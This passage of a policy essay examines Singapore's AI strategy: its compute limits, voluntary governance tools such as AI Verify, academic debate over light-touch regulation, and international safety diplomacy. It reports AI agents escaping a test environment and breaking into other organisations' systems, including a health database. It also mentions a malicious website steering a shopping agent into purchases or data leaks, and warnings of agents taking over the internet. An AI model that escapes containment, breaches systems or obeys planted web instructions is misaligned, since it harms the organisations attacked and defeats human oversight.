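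The limits matter more for the goal of becoming a global hub. With 320 H100s, researchers can adapt existing models to Southeast Asian languages or train smaller ones, but they can't train a model to rival the best from Google or OpenAI. A leading AI company would need a large share of Singapore's new capacity to train such a model there, and officials would have to decide whether that should take priority over other uses.

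Even so, people can work on leading models far from the chips. Yi Tay, a Singaporean researcher, leads one of Google DeepMind's teams in Singapore working on Gemini, Google's main AI model. Such a team brings skills and high-paying jobs to Singapore even if Google trains Gemini elsewhere. Singapore could become an important centre for AI research with most of the computing done abroad, but it would then depend on foreign companies and governments for continued access to that computing.

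Demand for local capacity could still grow quickly. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses much more computing than a chatbot answering a question, and the government wants agents in hospitals, banks and ports. Singapore can send much of that work abroad, but the systems that must run locally will compete for the same limited land and power.

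## Whether voluntary rules can make Singapore a trusted hub

Singapore can hope to compete with much larger countries on trust, which requires no land and very little electricity. A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether it works as promised and who will be responsible if it doesn't. The European Union and China have written rules specifically for AI. Singapore has no general AI law and relies on guidance, testing tools and diplomacy, alongside laws that apply whether or not AI is involved.

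### Guidance, tests and diplomacy

The oldest part of this system is the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that deploy AI. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) interpret its launch at the World Economic Forum in 2019 as a signal that Singapore was open for business but would insist on some minimum standards. The government revised the guide in 2020 and added versions for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that, in the version for agents, the government asks organisations to have a person review high-stakes or irreversible actions and to tell users when they are dealing with an agent.

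AI Verify, launched in 2022, lets a company check its AI systems against eleven ethical principles, including transparency, safety and security. The software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability (whether people can understand why a system gave an answer) and robustness (whether it still works when conditions change). A fairness test might show that a lending model rejects one group of applicants more often than another. For the other eight principles, the company needs other evidence, such as its own records.

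Generative AI is harder to test because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In February 2025, Singapore launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to establish good practice for testing generative AI applications.

The government also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and, according to Mondaq, a memorandum with the United Kingdom on AI safety in November 2024. In 2025 it organised the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a document on priorities for safety research worldwide. Allen and colleagues see Singapore's influence in the guide to AI governance that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued in 2024. All this is good evidence that other governments take Singapore seriously, but weaker evidence that the AI systems people use in Singapore are safe.

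### The case for waiting

Harjani opens his 2025 essay for Issues in Science and Technology with an exchange at that year's World Economic Forum. Haslinda Amin, a Bloomberg journalist, described Singapore as "pretty relaxed" about regulating AI. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, replied that the country had an elaborate code of conduct and a "very light touch in terms of regulation", which left room to adjust as the technology changed.

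Colorado's experience gives this argument some support. The state passed an AI law and then limited it, according to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). A government that starts with guidance can watch how companies apply it before deciding which parts to enforce. Allen and colleagues call this "quasi-regulation" and add that Singapore can legislate quickly when it wants to. Waiting is therefore less risky in Singapore than in a country where a bill can take years to pass.

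Existing law also provides a good deal of protection. People harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence or breach of contract, and the Personal Data Protection Act restricts how organisations use personal data. But Singapore has no product liability law. In many countries, such a law lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness, which may be hard to do when even the developer can't fully explain what the system did.

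### Harjani's view since 2021

In their December 2021 commentary for RSIS, Harjani and Teo doubted that lists of ethical principles did much to prevent harm. They warned of "trust-washing", in which a box-ticking exercise makes a company's system look more trustworthy than it is. They also wanted checks throughout development, because an ethical audit typically comes after a company has spent its money, when changing course is expensive.

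AI Verify addresses part of this complaint. A measured error rate is harder to fake than a statement of values, and the foundation behind AI Verify now has an accreditation programme for testers. But companies choose whether to use AI Verify, and those with badly flawed products have the least reason to do so.

As remedies, Harjani and Teo proposed that governments set clear standards for the AI they fund or buy, and add safety regulations like the EU's draft law, which sorted AI by risk and included stiff penalties. The first remedy would fit easily with light-touch regulation, because an agency can refuse to buy an untested system without any new law, and suppliers would listen to so large a customer.

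By 2025, Harjani was no longer recommending rules like the EU's. He wrote that calling Singapore relaxed assumes that the EU's AI Act is the gold standard. Still, he found it unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines were sufficient, and thought Singapore was unlikely to stay "pretty relaxed". He named three challenges:

- **Rivalry between the United States and China.** Both see dominance in AI as decisive for global leadership, and Singapore has strong ties with each.
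- **Social costs at home.** The digital divide has left many elderly Singaporeans ambivalent about the Smart Nation programme. Scams, manipulation and job losses could add to the strain in a country that prizes social cohesion.
- **The safety of deployed systems.** Harjani thought the debate dwelt on accidental bias and neglected people who deliberately misuse or fool AI, for example by tricking a driverless car or a face-recognition gate.

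His most specific suggestion, on the third challenge, was that governments could extend existing cybersecurity rules to AI, starting from a list of known attacks and defences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2024.

In his 2026 chapter for Nachiappan, Harjani calls flexibility "crucial", which is close to the government's own position. He still questions, as he did in 2021, whether the current approach can handle the risks, but the measures he recommends are much weaker. He no longer calls for safety regulations, though he neither withdraws the earlier call nor explains why he stopped making it. Part of the difference may come from his co-authors, since he co-wrote both of the 2021 commentaries that asked for such rules.

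### A law professor's reply

Jason Grant Allen, who directs the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University (SMU), replied to Harjani in the Fall 2025 issue of Issues in Science and Technology. In *A difficult act to maintain*, Allen (2025) argued that light-touch regulation is itself "a political and economic settlement", though it can look like a decision to hold back. By his account, it helps capital and technology flow through Singapore and leaves companies to build most of the infrastructure.

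Allen also rejected the idea that innovation needs protection from government. American defence spending and East Asian industrial policy helped create the chip industry on which AI depends, and Singapore owes much of its place in that industry to the state. This history is accurate but doesn't settle the argument, because a government can speed up a technology by funding it and still slow it down by regulating it badly.

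Harjani asks whether Singapore's rules can contain the risks of AI. Allen also asks who benefits from the AI that companies are building and what the downsides are. He is more specific about the remedy too, suggesting that Singapore may need to give technology firms less latitude and "harden" regulation in particular sectors, though he does not say which. In his 2026 chapter, Harjani comes closer to Allen's view of light-touch regulation, describing it as part of the approach to attracting investment and talent.

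Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at SMU, is more confident in the current approach. Lim argues in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that enforceable existing laws, targeted new ones and measurable testing can make the digital economy safe without a general AI law.

### Which rules have hardened

The government has followed something like Lim's model. Its answers to Parliament in 2025 and 2026 describe a mixture of binding laws and guidance:

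| Use or misuse of AI | Main rule | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Faked content about election candidates | Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Yes |
| Scams | Online Criminal Harms Act | Yes |
| Online harassment | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Yes |
| Decisions about employees | Workplace Fairness Act | Yes, once in force |
| Financial services | Monetary Authority of Singapore guidelines | No; at consultation |
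| Healthcare | AI in Healthcare Guidelines | No |
| AI agents | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | No |
| Chatbots | Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots | No |

MDDI (2025) listed the online safety law, one of the newer additions, as an upcoming bill in October 2025. According to Conventus Law, the resulting Act meant the government was to set up an Online Safety Commission by June 2026 to deal with harms such as AI-enabled harassment.

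The binding laws in the table mostly cover wrongs that people can commit with or without AI, such as fraud, harassment and unfair dismissal. Guidance covers most of what organisations should do to make an AI system safe, although older laws on road traffic and health products address some uses. This falls well short of the sector-by-sector hardening that Allen suggested. Rules may harden first in finance and healthcare, since MDDI (2026) told Parliament in July that guidelines in specific sectors give regulators useful feedback for future policies.

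Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked when guidance will become law. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, one asked about compulsory content filters and watermarks. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. The ministry promised to keep monitoring and adjusting the framework but did not say what would make it enforceable.

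In July the ministry gave a fuller answer, saying it would consider how organisations deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. When another member asked about tighter rules in August, MDDI referred back to that reply.

These criteria are sensible, but a company can't use them to predict when it will face a binding rule. That is awkward for a country that promotes itself as reliable. Investors like light regulation, but they also like to know what rules to expect, and a government that can legislate quickly can surprise them.

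### Deepfakes, attacks and agents

Later events support Harjani's warning about deliberate misuse. In his 2026 chapter, he notes that deepfakes have become more realistic and cheaper to produce, and that an AI-driven disinformation campaign on YouTube targeted Prime Minister Wong in February. MDDI described a 2024 fraud in which criminals used a deepfake video call to impersonate a company's chief financial officer and trick an employee into transferring $25.6 million. Criminals have tried similar schemes on executives in Singapore.

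No voluntary framework will stop such criminals, who will ignore it. The government recognises this and relies on police powers and election law against the worst abuses. Harjani doubts that any legal measure, including a ban like Australia's on social media for children under 16, offers an easy solution to AI's social harms.

Attackers can also exploit AI agents. Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*, reports Teo's warning that a malicious website could mislead a shopping agent into making unwanted purchases or leaking personal details. Harjani described a version of this threat in 2025. The danger grows with what the agent can do, since one that can spend money is a better target than a chatbot that only answers questions.

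In 2025 Harjani contrasted harm from biased design with harm from outside attackers. In the most striking incidents of 2026, AI systems themselves broke into other organisations' systems, which fits neither category. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. OpenAI had not intended the attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google reported that their own systems had hacked other organisations. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a health database in June.

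Singapore's government agencies had reported no attack by an unsupervised agent as of early October, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The government is nevertheless reviewing its frameworks for more autonomous systems, as CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports. It is also testing agents in isolated environments with companies such as Google.

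Ministers have begun to compare AI with industries that depend on public trust. Teo said that AI would in time need something like the thousands of standards and regulations behind civil aviation, according to *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026). In a speech covered in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026), Tan Kiat How compared AI with finance, saying that Singapore had become a financial centre because people from many countries could operate there with confidence.

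Both comparisons favour Harjani's 2021 position over the government's current one. People trust airlines and banks partly because regulators license and inspect them and can shut them down. Teo answers that safeguards for advanced AI are still taking shape and need more research. That is a fair reason to delay detailed technical standards, but a weaker one for leaving basic duties voluntary, such as having a person approve an agent's most dangerous actions.

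### Binding rules abroad

The government has called for stricter AI rules internationally than it has yet imposed at home. In September 2026 it joined the EU and about 20 other countries in a declaration on the most powerful AI models. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the declaration as a call for binding international oversight in place of corporate self-regulation. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the United Nations that countries should explore all options, including a framework convention on AI safeguards, and called for rigorous testing before deployment.

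Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, said that rules "do not stop us or slow us down", a change of tone from Wong's 2023 warning about stifling innovation. Harjani and Teo had argued in 2021 that someone needed to answer the belief that ethics holds AI back, and Balakrishnan was now doing so.

The difference between home and abroad arises because Singapore's Parliament has authority over a bank or hospital that uses an AI model in Singapore, but little authority over the American companies that build many of the most powerful models.

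In October, Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, again modelled on aviation. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on incident categories and share information about failures and near misses. Wong pointed out that near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements. The Australian breach, which became public about three months after it happened, shows why faster sharing would help. Singapore could strengthen its case by requiring organisations at home to report serious AI failures. This would also give it more information to share.

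### Between Washington and Beijing

The pull of the two powers is harder to assess. Harjani finds neutrality "quaint" but thinks choosing a side would have lasting consequences well beyond AI. In 2025 he also worried that the regional order built around ASEAN might be unravelling. Indonesia had joined BRICS, a group that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, and three other Southeast Asian countries were interested.

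In their introduction to the 2026 report, Nachiappan and Rafitrandi expect Singapore to stay closely tied to American technology while maintaining its economic links with China. The United States already uses export controls and investment screening to keep advanced technology from China. If it tightened those controls on countries that trade with both sides, Singapore could lose access to chips even if its companies followed the Model Framework. Harjani gives no example of either power punishing Singapore over AI, so this remains a possible harm.

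Neutrality still works in some areas. Ant International, which grew out of a Chinese company, is working with the American firms Mastercard and Visa and Singapore's central bank on common ways to identify AI agents that make payments. Shops need such standards to know who authorised an agent's purchase and who is responsible if it goes wrong. The government wants a similar role in setting global rules. Balakrishnan said in October that a few powerful states and technology firms must not monopolise them (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*).

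"Quaint" is therefore too strong a word for technical standards, because companies from both countries can gain by cooperating on them in Singapore. It fits chips better, since Singapore cannot easily replace its American suppliers.

### Superintelligence

Harjani and Teo wrote in 2021 that AI was "a considerable distance" from being able to scale itself, and thought another "AI winter", a fall in investment and research, was possible. This was a fair description of 2021 but a poor guide to the next five years. ChatGPT appeared within a year. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the company, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to develop models that could improve themselves. Amodei called for slower progress, and Elon Musk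 and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

Harjani was more alert to this possibility in 2025. He observed that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and preferred to deal with the technology as it stood. He doubted that this approach would be enough and wrote that countries needed to prepare even if they disagreed about the forecasts, which looks like good advice after the incidents of 2026.

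His description of the government is now out of date. In his UN speech, Balakrishnan named the loss of control of autonomous systems as one of three main risks from AI, along with weapons of mass destruction and wide social disruption. He thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt, and he wanted institutions that could set safeguards and intervene when systems misbehaved.

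Singapore's own contribution is likely to be in testing. Its AI Safety Institute evaluates models for safety risks, and Teo wants to strengthen the country's ability to assess the most advanced ones. The institute will need access to foreign companies' models to do this, sometimes before their release. Singapore has no law that requires those companies to grant access.
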